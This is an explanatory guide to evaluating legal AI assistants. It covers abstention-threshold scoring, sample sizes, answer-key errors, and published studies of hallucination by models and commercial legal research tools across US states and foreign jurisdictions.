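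With this penalty, answering pays only when the assistant's chance of being right is higher than t. If that chance is p, the average score for answering is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The result is positive when p is greater than t and negative when p is smaller. An assistant that is 80% sure should therefore answer at t = 0.75, because answering would on average gain it 0.2 points, and decline at t = 0.9, because answering would on average lose it 1 point.

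Other studies use the same rule with different numbers. In 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer, t for declining and 0 for a mistake, because they think this version is easier to understand. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −t for a mistake. At any one threshold, all three versions rank assistants in the same order. Totals from different versions are not comparable, so a tester should check which version a published score uses.

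In an invented example, 60 of 100 questions depend on common rules and 40 on minority rules. Assistant A answers all 100, while Assistant B declines 18, nearly all about minority rules.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Common rules (60): right / wrong / declined | 57 / 3 / 0 | 56 / 2 / 2 |
| Minority rules (40): right / wrong / declined | 22 / 18 / 0 | 21 / 3 / 16 |
| Accuracy | 79% | 77% |
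| Score at t = 0.5 | 58 | 72 |
| Score at t = 0.75 | 16 | 62 |
| Score at t = 0.9 | −110 | 32 |

A gives 79 right answers and B gives 77. At t = 0.5, A loses 21 points for its 21 mistakes and scores 58, while B loses five points for its five mistakes and scores 72. At t = 0.9, A loses 189 points and B loses 45. Because A has two more right answers than B but 16 more wrong ones, it scores higher only if the penalty for a mistake is less than an eighth of the credit for a right answer, a weighting that few people relying on legal advice would accept.

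An assistant scores below zero when its accuracy on the questions it answered is lower than t, which means it would have done better to decline every question. A was right on 79% of its answers, so its total turns negative once t passes 0.79. B's total is positive at t = 0.9, but its score on minority rules alone is −6, because it was right on 21 of the 24 questions it answered (87.5%). B is much more careful than A, but it still answered a few too many minority-rule questions for that threshold.

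The threshold should depend on who will use the answers. A wrong answer wastes some time for a lawyer who checks every answer against the statute, but a tenant who trusts it may lose a claim. Reporting the score at several thresholds lets readers choose their own.

### Checking that the threshold makes a difference

A tester can state the scoring rule in the question or apply it only when grading. Stating it is fairer, because the assistant can then take the penalty for a wrong answer into account. But Kalai and colleagues note that real users rarely specify a confidence threshold, so a test without the rule is closer to ordinary use. Running both versions shows whether the assistant is cautious only when the question states the rule.

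An assistant that declines often may still not be following the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point. In a separate experiment, Moon gave the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, and the threshold still barely affected their decisions. Poor estimates of their own accuracy therefore can't fully explain why the threshold had so little effect.

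Larger models seem to do better, since the four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested declined more often as the threshold rose. All four still scored below zero when the penalty for a mistake was 3 or 9 points. A tester can check for the problem by asking the same questions at two or more thresholds. An assistant that follows the rule should never decline a question at 0.5 and then answer it at 0.9. Without the added line, one of Moon's models made this kind of inconsistent choice on up to 40% of questions.

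### Three further measures

The score combines several kinds of behavior, so the tester should also report three other figures.

**Coverage**, the share of questions answered, is 100% for A and 82% for B. B's coverage falls to 60% on minority rules, so a buyer who plans to ask mostly about those rules should expect B to decline about two questions in five.

**Pair accuracy** is the share of pairs in which both answers are correct. An assistant that always states the majority rule could answer half of the questions correctly and still get no pairs right. Yang and colleagues found a related weakness in models, which often chose the correct set of outcomes for three jurisdictions from a list but failed to match each outcome to its jurisdiction. Like ordinary accuracy, pair accuracy gives no credit for declining to answer, so the tester should count pairs with one right answer and one refusal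 separately from pairs with one right answer and one mistake.

**The majority-rule share** is the proportion of wrong answers on minority-rule questions that state the majority rule. If 15 of A's 18 wrong answers did so, its share would be 83%. Either interference or sensible guessing could produce that result, and asking again with the text of the rule included helps to tell them apart. B gave only three wrong answers on these questions, too few for a meaningful percentage.

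The tester also has to rule out a state's own old law before attributing a wrong answer to another state's rule, as with the answer "21 days" for Washington. Feng counted every repeated wrong answer that matched another state's Medicaid limit and found 37 cases for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 47 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of those numbers had also appeared in the state's own records, as an earlier limit or a different way of stating the current one. Excluding them reduced the counts to 8 and 15. When a wrong answer has two possible origins, the tester should record it as ambiguous.

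### How many questions are enough

A answered 22 of 40 questions correctly, or 55%, but the margin of error is large. For a share p measured on n questions, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.55 and n = 40, that is about 15 percentage points, so A's true accuracy on questions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 380 questions.

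The two-point difference in accuracy between A and B could easily be due to chance in a test of 100 questions, but the difference in mistakes, 21 against 5, is unlikely to be.

Showing that errors are rare takes more questions than many buyers expect. An assistant with a true error rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of answering 300 independent questions without a mistake. A tester therefore needs about 300 answers without an error to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. One mistake raises the number to about 475. Forty answers without an error show only that the rate is probably below about 7%. Refusals don't count toward these totals, so an assistant that answered 60% of questions would have to be asked 500 to produce 300 answers.

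The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. Asking 40 questions ten times each helps measure how consistent an assistant is, but it doesn't produce 400 independent questions. Questions that differ only in the move-out date also add little, because an assistant that has the wrong number of days for the statute will get them all wrong. OpenExempt can produce thousands of questions, but they all cover the law of only six jurisdictions, so they can't measure how well a model handles the other 45 states.

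The mix of questions also affects the result. A was right on 95% of common rules and 55% of minority rules. If common rules made up 90% of the test instead of 60%, A's accuracy would rise from 79% to 91% even though the assistant hadn't changed. A tester who deliberately chose difficult rules should report the two groups separately and not present the overall figure as the error rate a typical user would see.

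### How a test goes wrong

Mistakes in the answer key lower a good assistant's score, and a high threshold lowers it further. If three of 100 answers in the key are wrong, an assistant that gets the law right every time will score 97%. At t = 0.9 it would score 70 instead of 100, because each correct answer marked wrong earns no point and incurs a nine-point penalty. Official compilations can also omit laws, which matters for *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), a study of surveys of state statutes. The tester should recheck the law whenever several assistants agree on an answer that the key marks as wrong, but should not change the key based on their agreement alone, since they may all have made the same mistake.

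Leaked questions inflate scores. Publishing the test is the most obvious way to leak it, but typing questions into a commercial assistant can also leak them, because the company that runs it may keep them. Buyers should check the terms on data use first and keep some questions in reserve. Any samples given to a vendor should cover rules that aren't on the test, because one version of a question can reveal the answer to another. Yang and colleagues kept all questions based on the same facts together when they divided their collection into training and test sets.

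If the law changes after the answer key is written, an assistant with access to the latest statute might lose points for a correct answer. Including a date in the question reduces this risk, but an assistant may overlook the date and give the newer rule. The tester should therefore recheck every source on the day of the test and remove any question whose answer has changed until someone updates the key.

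## Testing an assistant that answers from memory

The simplest way to test an assistant is to turn off its search tools, so that every answer comes from what the model learned in training. Lawyers shouldn't use an assistant this way, but the test shows how it answers when a search fails or never runs. The best models now do far better than those in the first published tests, so the date of a result matters.

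### Federal court cases

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, drew 5,000 random cases from each level of the US federal courts: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts, where most federal cases begin. They asked four models questions such as who wrote the opinion, whether the court reversed the decision below, and what the case established. Hallucination rates ranged from 58% for ChatGPT 4 to 88% for Llama 2.

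Errors were most common for the lowest courts. When asked which court had decided a case, ChatGPT 4 was always right for the Supreme Court, but wrong for 49% of appeals cases and 83% of district court cases. Part of this difference arises because a guess was much more likely to be wrong for a district court. The citation in each question revealed the level of the court, which left one possible answer for the Supreme Court, 13 for the courts of appeals and 94 for the district courts.

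Most courts of appeals cover a region called a circuit. The models did best on the circuits that include California, New York, Pennsylvania and Massachusetts and tended to do worst on those in the middle of the country, but error rates ranged only from roughly 68% to 76%. The D.C. Circuit, which lawyers consider one of the most influential, had the highest error rate, so a court's reputation is a poor guide to how accurately models answer questions about its cases.

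The prominence of the individual case was a better predictor of hallucination. Dahl and colleagues measured prominence by how central a case was in the network of citations between cases. Even among Supreme Court decisions, the models hallucinated less about prominent ones, and for three of the four models the hallucination rate fell sharply above the 90th percentile of prominence. This fits the explanation that models learn best what their training text repeats most. The models also hallucinated more about the oldest and newest Supreme Court decisions than about those from the 1950s and 1960s.

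### Everyday problems in three cities

Curran and colleagues tested models mostly on statutes. They took 100 posts from a legal advice forum on Reddit, 25 each on housing, employment, family matters, and crime or traffic, and rewrote them as short scenarios that could happen anywhere. Three models answered each scenario for Los Angeles, London and Sydney, which produced 900 answers. Each answer had to cite and summarize the exact provision that supported it.

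Two lawyers looked up the provisions and graded the summaries. A summary that was right in most but not all essential respects counted as a minor hallucination, as did a citation to a slightly wrong subsection. Anything worse was a major hallucination. A model could give a tenant the right advice and still add to the hallucination rate, as happened with the 21-day deposit deadline. The rate of major hallucinations is more useful to someone who cares more about the advice than the citation.

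| City | Any hallucination | Major hallucination | Any hallucination, counting only answers that cited a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 50% |
| London | 55% | 37% | 61% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 68% |

The last column is calculated from the published counts. The models could reply that no written law applied. They did so 86 times, and the first two columns count those replies as free of hallucination. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 75 of them. Its overall hallucination rate of 53% is similar to GPT-4o's 52% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 56%, but when it did cite a law, it hallucinated 71% of the time. The other two models' rates barely change when those replies are excluded.

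Only 0.5% of the answers cited a law that did not exist. In the other errors, the law was real, but either the provision number did not exist or the summary did not match the text. A tool that only checked whether the cited law was real would have missed nearly all the errors.

The Sydney results suggest that the models were more reliable on national law than on state law. Of the 33 answers that cited Australia's national employment statute, 39% contained a hallucination, compared with all 32 answers that cited the New South Wales tenancy statute. The lawyers graded only 13 of the Sydney housing answers as minor hallucinations, so most of the 32 probably contained major ones.

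Some of this gap comes from the subject, because housing had the highest hallucination rate in every city. But Sydney's rate for housing was 79%, compared with 55% in Los Angeles and 61% in London, while its rate for employment was 41%, slightly lower than in the other two cities. Family law, which is also mostly national in Australia, fits the pattern less well, because Sydney's rate was 56%, about the same as London's 55% but well above Los Angeles's 43%.

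Newer versions have replaced all three models, so these percentages do not describe current products. The comparison between state and national law is still worth repeating on a current assistant, and could be done with 40 or 50 questions on each kind of law.

### The same facts under Chinese, Californian and German law

In August 2026, Yang and colleagues published results for much newer models. Their 6,149 questions cover 55 legal issues, such as a minor's purchases, under the law of China, California and Germany. In the first of three tasks, the model chooses the correct conclusion for one named jurisdiction. In the second, it chooses the option that lists the correct conclusions for all three jurisdictions. In the third, it matches each jurisdiction to a conclusion from a pool.

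| Model | One jurisdiction | Correct combination | All three matched | Citation score, one jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% | 60.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 99.1% | 40.5% | 46.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% | 97.0% | 27.6% | 52.2 |

Llama is a clear example of the weakness in matching that Yang and colleagues reported. It matched 78% of the Californian conclusions, 66% of the German and 42% of the Chinese, but matched all three conclusions on only 28% of questions.

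GPT-5.6's results are harder to explain. It matched 47% to 51% of the conclusions for each jurisdiction, and all three on 44% of questions. These figures imply that it got all three wrong on at least two questions in five. If it had been mixing up two jurisdictions, it would usually have got the third one right, and the separate scores would be much higher than the combined one. Its citation score also fell from 39 to 19 between the second and third tasks, even though that score does not depend on whether the answer is right. Gemini's scores show the same pattern.

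The grading software may have been unable to read about half of these two models' replies, perhaps because of their format. If so, GPT-5.6's score of 43.7% would greatly understate how well it can keep the three legal systems apart. A tester who gets a result like this should read the raw replies before drawing a conclusion. Claude Opus 4.8's score of 86.9% is at least evidence that a model can do the task.

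The citation score is an F1 score, shown here on a scale of 0 to 100, that compares the sources a model cites with those in the answer key. If the key lists two provisions and the model cites three, one of which is in the key, then one-third of its citations match the key and it has found half of the key's sources. That gives an F1 of 40. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every single-jurisdiction question correctly but had a citation score of only 46. Citing a real provision that is missing from the key also lowers the score, so the result does not show that the model invented sources. But a lawyer could not have relied on its citations to confirm its answers.

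The scores in the first column are near-perfect partly because the team dropped or rewrote questions on which GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro disagreed. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are direct successors of two of these models, so they were unlikely to get many of the remaining questions wrong. DeepSeek's newer V4 model still scored only 84.8%, so the filter did not guarantee a high score.

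All three jurisdictions are also large. China and Germany are countries with national legal codes, and California is the most populous US state.

### Newer models and less familiar law

Late-2026 studies have tested models on law they have probably seen less of. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gave 33 models 500 questions based on Thai court decisions and scored the answers from 0 to 10 using the Thai bar exam's grading rules. Without a search tool, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 and GPT-6.1 Sol 6.90. The open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored between 0.95 and 3.92. A buyer therefore has good reason to find out which model a product uses, especially if the product runs on the firm's own computers.

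The best models have almost stopped inventing Thai statutes. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections from memory, and all of them existed. At the other extreme, 53% of the sections cited by Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small open-weight model, did not exist. But a model can also cite a real section that is wrong for the case. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared the models' citations with the sections the courts had relied on, no model answering from memory had an F1 score above about 0.60.

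In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) show that models' results depend heavily on the format of the question. They tested 15 models, none from the leading families of the second half of 2026, on 305 multiple-choice questions and 737 that required a written answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right. On the written answers, no model scored above 0.451 out of 1 for correctness, which measures how closely an answer matches an expert's, not the share of answers that were right. In a sample the researchers examined more closely, only about half of the laws the models cited were correct.

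The models also tended to make the same mistakes. When several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. Asking a second assistant is therefore a weak way to check the first.

An assistant can also err by leaving out relevant law, and a lawyer who looks up every citation in its answer still won't learn which laws are missing. In *GPBam*, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) had 32 models write full legal opinions on 81 practice cases from a German exam course in public law, which covers disputes between citizens and the state. Three AI judges scored the opinions from 0 to 100 against a reference solution. Claude Opus 5 scored 76.4, Gemini 3.7 Flash 67.1 and the next model 43.8. On average, the models cited 14.5 provisions where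 the reference solution cited 52.

About 39% of the provisions in the reference solutions were state law, so a model could not write a complete opinion from national law alone. Zubaer and colleagues also asked the models to recite statutes from memory, and the models that recited best tended to write the best opinions. But the provisions they took from the exam solutions for this test all came from a collection of federal law, so the study does not show how well the models remember state law.

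The closest thing to a direct test for small US jurisdictions is Feng's study of Medicaid income limits in all 50 states and Washington, D.C. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the right limit 59% of the time for pregnancy coverage, 48% for infants and 21% for parents. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 57%, 68% and 28% of the time. It once gave New York's limit for infants, 405% of the federal poverty level, as New Mexico's. Many of the errors about parents were outdated figures, because some states set that limit in dollars and the equivalent percentage changes every year.

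Feng allowed the models little or no reasoning before they answered, so they might do better in ordinary use. The study shows that models often get state-specific numbers wrong, but it does not compare large states with small ones, so it does not show whether a user in Wyoming is worse off than one in Texas. None of these studies tested US city ordinances or court filing rules.

### Whether extra legal training helps

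Some vendors advertise models with additional training on legal text, but in published tests this training has done little to improve how much law a model can recall. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that nine models with extra training on Thai or legal text recalled little more Thai law than comparable models without it. In the test by Zubaer and colleagues, a model adapted to German tax law scored 17.8, lower than three of the four general models closest to it in size. Tax law is only one part of public law, so this was a demanding test of whether the training carries over.

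Legal training can improve skills other than recall. In *LegalCiteBench* (2026), a model trained on legal text was the best at finding citation errors, but every type of model had great difficulty recalling the exact citations from real court opinions.

Training can also make a model depend on being given the text of the law. *GRACE* (2026) describes a small model trained to answer questions about Canadian law with the statute provided. When the model had the text, 19.5% of its citations had no support in the source, compared with 83.2% when it did not. Without the text, it also quoted the law more often than the version without the extra training did. It had apparently learned to write as if it had the statute, even when it didn't. A buyer considering a specialized model should test it both with and without its search tool.

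### What a high score for one jurisdiction means

Llama 3.3 70B appears in three of these studies, so its scores can help compare the tests. It got 96% of the German single-jurisdiction questions right in the test by Yang and colleagues, and 66% of Manrique and colleagues' multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. In the third study, its German public-law opinions scored 16.8 out of 100. The drop from 96% to 16.8 within one country's law is too large to put down to the subject alone, although public law may be harder than contract or family law. Choosing the right conclusion from a short list takes much less knowledge than finding the relevant laws and explaining how they apply.

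GPT-5.6 shows a similar contrast. It scored 99.6% when it could choose from a list, but the version Feng tested gave the right Medicaid limit for parents 28% of the time when it had to supply the number itself. Reasoning was switched off in the second test, which probably explains some of the difference.

A high score on questions about one named jurisdiction is good evidence that an assistant can recognize the correct result in well-documented areas of that jurisdiction's law. It is a sensible minimum requirement, since an assistant that fails such a test is unlikely to handle harder questions. But it is weak evidence that the assistant can state the rule without a list of options or cite the right provision, and almost no evidence of how well it knows a neighboring state's law.

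A buyer who sees a score of 99% in a vendor's presentation should ask whether the questions were multiple-choice, how the vendor selected them and which jurisdictions they covered. A landlord's lawyer in Buffalo would learn more from 40 written-answer questions about New York and Buffalo housing law, each asked again with the same facts set in another state.

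## Testing an assistant that searches legal sources

In published tests, assistants that search legal sources are more accurate than those that answer from memory. But searching adds new ways to fail, and several of them affect rules that differ between states. Legal research products usually list their sources, so a tester can often see whether a mistake came from the search or the model.

### Where a search for a local rule fails

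Suppose a tenant in Seattle asks when her landlord has to return her deposit. Many systems turn the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, having already done the same for every passage in the collection. They then give the model the few passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. An error at any step can keep the tenant from learning that the limit is 30 days.

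The collection an assistant searches may not contain the rule, because state agencies put many rules in regulations or policy documents, which a collection of statutes leaves out. *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, published in March 2026 by Mohamed Afane and three colleagues at Stanford, includes a question about whether people who look only for part-time work can collect unemployment benefits. The team's own tool searched only statutes, so it could not find the Utah, Oregon and Nevada rules, which are in regulations or policy documents.

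Even when the rule is there, the search may miss it because of its local wording. To save computing time, the same tool used keyword filters to discard provisions that looked irrelevant. Federal law requires unemployment coverage at nonprofits with at least four workers. States that also cover smaller nonprofits word the rule in many different ways, so the filters sometimes removed the right provision. Searching by meaning can instead return a source that uses a similar phrase for an unrelated idea. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked LexisNexis's assistant, Lexis+ AI, about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts. It relied on a source about "moral turpitude".

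A search can also return a provision from the wrong state or on the wrong topic. Deposit statutes in different states use much the same words, so California's may match the Seattle question as closely as Washington's does. Searching one state's code at a time largely prevents wrong-state results. Afane and colleagues' tool searched that way, and in a test of 1,647 questions they traced only two of its errors to a citation from the wrong state.

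Citations to law on the wrong topic are harder to prevent. When the team asked whether Alaska can deduct overpaid food stamps from someone's unemployment benefits, Westlaw AI answered yes and cited four provisions. They concerned child support, agreements with other states, overpaid unemployment benefits, and collecting debts within the food stamp program. None allows the deduction. All four are real Alaska provisions, so checking that they exist and come from the right state would not have caught the error.

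Expired provisions cause errors because legislatures often leave them in the code. A Vermont statute contains an earnings test for extra weeks of unemployment benefits that applied only to benefit years starting between January 1988 and March 1993. The statute's next paragraph contains the current test. Afane and colleagues' tool answered that Michigan "uses" a formula that the state's statute limits to benefit years starting before October 2000. The question had not said whether expired rules counted, which is another reason to put a date in every question. Similarly, Lexis+ AI told Magesh and colleagues that camping on state land in Missouri was a crime, citing the case in which the Missouri Supreme Court had struck down the ban.

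Finally, the model can misread the right text. In *AI for Statutory Simplification*, Hariri and Ho (2025) checked 30 answers by hand. The search put the right section among its top five results 93% of the time, but when it did, the answer was correct only 77% of the time. With so few answers, the margin of error on the 77% figure is about 16 percentage points.

Such a mistake is easy to make with a Utah statute that bars the agency from recovering its attorney's fees and costs if its own error caused an overpayment. The person must still repay the money, but a hasty reader could conclude that they get to keep it. A model can also apply a more common rule instead of the one in the text in front of it, as Doyle and Tucker found with minority rules.

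### Commercial products in 2024

Magesh and colleagues ran the first systematic test of commercial legal research assistants between March and May 2024. They publicly registered their 202 questions before starting, so they could not choose the questions that made the products look worst. They tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. AI-Assisted Research searches the cases and statutes in Westlaw, which Thomson Reuters owns. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles and guides by the company's lawyers.

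The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, so citing a real case from the wrong jurisdiction counted. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of questions, and Westlaw's assistant on 33%. All three did better than GPT-4 did without searching legal sources. With 202 questions, the margin of error is five to seven points, so the gap between Lexis and Westlaw is unlikely to be due to chance.

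Ask Practical Law AI's 17% hallucination rate is less impressive than it looks because the tool gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions, either declining to answer or citing nothing in support. Nearly half of its remaining answers contained a hallucination. Lexis+ AI had the same overall hallucination rate but gave incomplete answers to only 18% of the questions.

The researchers also looked for the causes of each hallucination. One was "inapplicable authority", their term for a source that comes from the wrong jurisdiction, court or statute, or that a later court has overruled. It contributed to 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 23% of Westlaw's. Because Westlaw hallucinated twice as often, inapplicable authority contributed to hallucinations on a similar share of all questions for both products, between 6% and 8%. Westlaw's extra hallucinations came mostly from mistakes in reasoning,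 which contributed to 61% of its total.

Thomson Reuters responded to the study in June 2024, saying its internal tests showed about 90% accuracy, "based on how our customers use it". In those tests, two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. The company suggested that the study included types of questions its customers rarely ask. Magesh and colleagues agree that their questions were deliberately hard and do not measure how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in daily work.

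The study found hallucinations in 33% of Westlaw's answers, while Thomson Reuters found about 10% inaccurate. These figures are more comparable than the study's 42% accuracy rate and the company's 90%, because the study counted an answer as accurate only if it was both correct and supported by the sources it cited. Thomson Reuters did not include its questions in its reply, so outsiders could not check whether easier questions explain the difference.

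LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024) advertised that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of a Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. According to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), Thomson Reuters had already objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for researching statutes and cases. LawSites later reported that the Stanford researchers had tested it first because Thomson Reuters had refused their requests for access to its Westlaw assistant.

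### A test built from 50 states' unemployment laws

The 2024 study covered many legal subjects, but only 70 of its questions were about differences between jurisdictions or recent changes. A later project asked about one subject, unemployment insurance, in every state. Unemployment insurance pays people who have lost their jobs, and each state runs its own program within federal limits. About half a dozen lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend roughly six months on each edition of a 200-page survey of the state laws.

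Hariri and Ho turned the 2023 edition into a set of questions called LaborBench. Some tables converted easily, such as one showing whether each state lets people have state income tax withheld from their benefits. Others listed only the states with a particular rule, such as a definition of "employer" that differs from the federal one. For these, the researchers made a yes-or-no question for every state and marked the unlisted states as "no".

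The test covered five models from 2024, most of them small and cheap. Without a search tool, the models were right 54% of the time on average. With one, they averaged 66%, and the best combination of search method and model reached 72%. Searching mainly helped the models find rules they would otherwise have missed. When the correct answer was "yes", they gave it 81% of the time, up from 52% without search, but 43% of their "yes" answers were still wrong.

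Less populous states tended to gain more from the search. Idaho's F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.30, while California's rose by 0.05. This fits the idea that models have learned less about the law of smaller states, but the link with population was moderate, and without the search Mississippi scored higher than any other state. A buyer in a small state is better off testing the assistant on that state's law than guessing from the state's size.

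### Westlaw AI, Lexis+ AI and STARA

Afane, Hariri, Ho and colleagues gave 1,647 of the yes-or-no questions to the survey tools in Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI. They also tested the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), which some of them had helped develop. STARA keeps track of where each provision appears in the code and adds any definitions and cross-references the provision depends on. A language model then reads each provision that passes the keyword filters and decides whether it answers the question.

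| Tool | Accuracy | Share of its "yes" answers that were right | Share of true "yes" answers it found | Wrong "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% | 596 |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% | 97 |
| STARA, original answer key | 83% | 76% | 87% | 181 |
| STARA, corrected answer key | 92% | 94% | 89% | 46 |

In one question, the two commercial products were asked which states have a second way of counting past wages for people who don't qualify under the usual method. Westlaw AI named too many states and Lexis+ AI named too few. The Labor Department listed 38 states. Westlaw AI named 49, including 37 of those 38, while Lexis+ AI named 19, including only 15 of them.

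Some of Westlaw AI's errors were invented rules with citations to real statutes. One of its answers was that employers in Tennessee could lower their unemployment tax rate by making voluntary payments within 120 days of the start of the year. The section it cited mentions neither the payments nor the deadline. The 120-day limit may come from federal law, which sets the same limit for states that do allow such payments. If so, the error is an example of interference from a federal rule.

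The paper gives inconsistent accuracy figures for the ordinary search-based system it compares the products with. The figure is 70% in the text but 66% in the table, which describes the system as the best from the earlier study. In fact, 66% was that study's average. Both commercial products scored below 66%, but Lexis+ AI's two-point gap could be due to chance.

The text and table also give different F1 scores for answering "yes" to every question, 0.73 in one and 0.67 in the other. Westlaw AI's results suggest that both are too high for the original answer key. Half of its "yes" answers were wrong, so it gave as many wrong "yes" answers as right ones. Its total errors, which also include the questions where it missed a correct "yes", therefore equal the number of questions whose correct answer was "yes". It was wrong on 42% of questions, so about 42% of the answers in the key were "yes".

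Always answering "yes" would then give an F1 score of about 0.59. Westlaw AI scored 0.64 and Lexis+ AI scored 0.41, so the paper's conclusion that both products did worse than this strategy seems to hold only for Lexis+ AI. Even so, Westlaw AI was right only 58% of the time, the same as if it had answered "no" to every question.

### The 135 provisions that government lawyers missed

When Afane and colleagues checked STARA's 181 apparent false "yes" answers against the statutes, they concluded that 135 were correct. The Labor Department's lawyers had missed the provisions supporting those answers, so LaborBench listed "no" as the correct answer. Of the other 46 answers, 44 were reasoning errors, many involving expired provisions, and two cited the wrong state.

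Many of the missed provisions concern when a state will let someone keep benefits it overpaid. For California, the survey listed financial hardship as the only ground for this. The statute also excuses people who were not at fault if repayment would be unfair, and allows the state to waive the debt if an employer pressured them into the claim. The survey had no entry for West Virginia on deducting overpaid food stamps, although a state statute clearly authorizes it. Michigan had the most gaps, with nine missing provisions among 31 questions.

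The lawyers had some of the same difficulties as the software. States use different terms for the same idea, and important language can be in a definition or a cross-reference far from the main rule. A statutory survey is therefore a good source of test questions, but its answers are risky to rely on even when experts wrote it. A "no" in the survey needs checking against the statute as much as a "yes" does.

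Correcting the key raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%, but the team did not rescore the commercial products. Rescoring could not have brought them level with STARA. If Westlaw AI had said "yes" to all 135 questions, its accuracy would have risen to about 66%. Lexis+ AI had only 97 apparent false "yes" answers, so its accuracy could have reached at most about 68%. Checking those products' other answers might have revealed more gaps in the survey. In a sample covering three question types, 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 apparent false "yes" answers were right, as were 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8.

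STARA's 92% may be somewhat too high. The team did not recheck questions that both STARA and the Labor Department had answered "no", so if both missed a provision, STARA's wrong answer still counts as correct. Some corrections also required judgment. For example, the team counted Minnesota as having a self-employment program because its training program works in much the same way. People with a stake in the tool made these decisions, so a buyer should give more weight to an independent test.

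The test conditions also favored STARA. Its developers wrote keyword filters for the specific questions on the test, while Westlaw AI accepted only 300 characters per question, so the team had to cut most of the explanation. The paper includes two of these shortened questions. One is about which employers count when a state decides whether a worker's misconduct rules out benefits, while STARA and Lexis+ AI had to say whether a state has rules on alcohol and drug testing. This may only be an error in the appendix, but if the team used that version, Westlaw AI lost points for answering a different question.

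STARA is also much slower than the commercial products, which advertise surveys in minutes. It takes about 3.3 hours to survey all 50 states on one question, or 50 minutes with four tasks running at once. Its score is evidence that software can do this work much better than the commercial products did, but lawyers using those products would not get the same results.

### When silence looks like "no"

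Lexis+ AI's survey lists the states where it found a relevant law. On the food stamp question, it left out Alabama and Alaska, and the researchers counted each omission as "no". That answer was right for Alaska, which has no such law, but wrong for Alabama, which does. A lawyer could not tell from the list which omission was an error.

Omissions were common. Lexis+ AI found only 8 of the 28 states on the Labor Department's list that let employers make voluntary payments to lower their tax rate. Someone advising a business in one of the other 20 could easily conclude that the option did not exist there.

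Lexis+ AI's answers also depended on how many states the researchers asked about at once. For eight states, they compared its answers to three questions about whether unemployment insurance excludes certain government jobs, such as elected office. They first asked the questions as part of a 50-state survey, then asked about no more than three states at a time. Of the 24 answers, 12 changed, and accuracy rose from about 66% to 83%.

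That means it got 16 right in the first round and 20 in the second. Because these were yes-or-no questions, every change either corrected a wrong answer or made a right one wrong, so the net gain of four came from eight corrections and four new errors. Asking about fewer states helped on average, but it did not make individual answers reliable. Westlaw AI gave the same answers both times, but only because it said "yes" to all 24 questions, and seven of those answers were wrong.

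One likely reason for such differences is that a search can return passages mostly from a single jurisdiction. *Navigating Global AI Regulation* (2026) describes a system for searching AI laws in many countries. When a question covered several jurisdictions, the search often returned many similar passages from one and none from another. The system's answers stayed faithful to the passages it found, but they addressed the question less fully. Software can reduce the problem by splitting the question and searching each jurisdiction separately. LexisNexis does not publish how its survey works, so the differences there may have another cause.

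Software can also be designed to answer "no" when none of the sources it retrieves seem relevant, as the instructions suggested in one of Hariri and Ho's experiments. The models found nothing relevant almost a fifth of the time. In those cases, when the correct answer was "yes", they gave it only 12% of the time.

A missing citation can mislead too. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's assistant sometimes repeated a statement from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software removed citations to cases with a warning flag but left the text in place, which would leave readers without a source for the statements that most need checking.

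A newer Lexis feature shows where it found nothing. In UNC Law Library's *Coming Soon* (2026), a librarian asked it for a 50-state survey on intentional infliction of emotional distress, a claim for outrageous conduct that causes severe mental suffering. For most states it returned "no statutes or regulations identified". That may be accurate, because this area of law comes mostly from court decisions, but a reader could take it to mean that those states don't recognize the claim. Westlaw AI returned more results but had no entry for Mississippi. Westlaw's older survey tool, which uses an index of related terms instead of generative AI, returned results for all 50 states, though the library warns that more results are not necessarily better ones.

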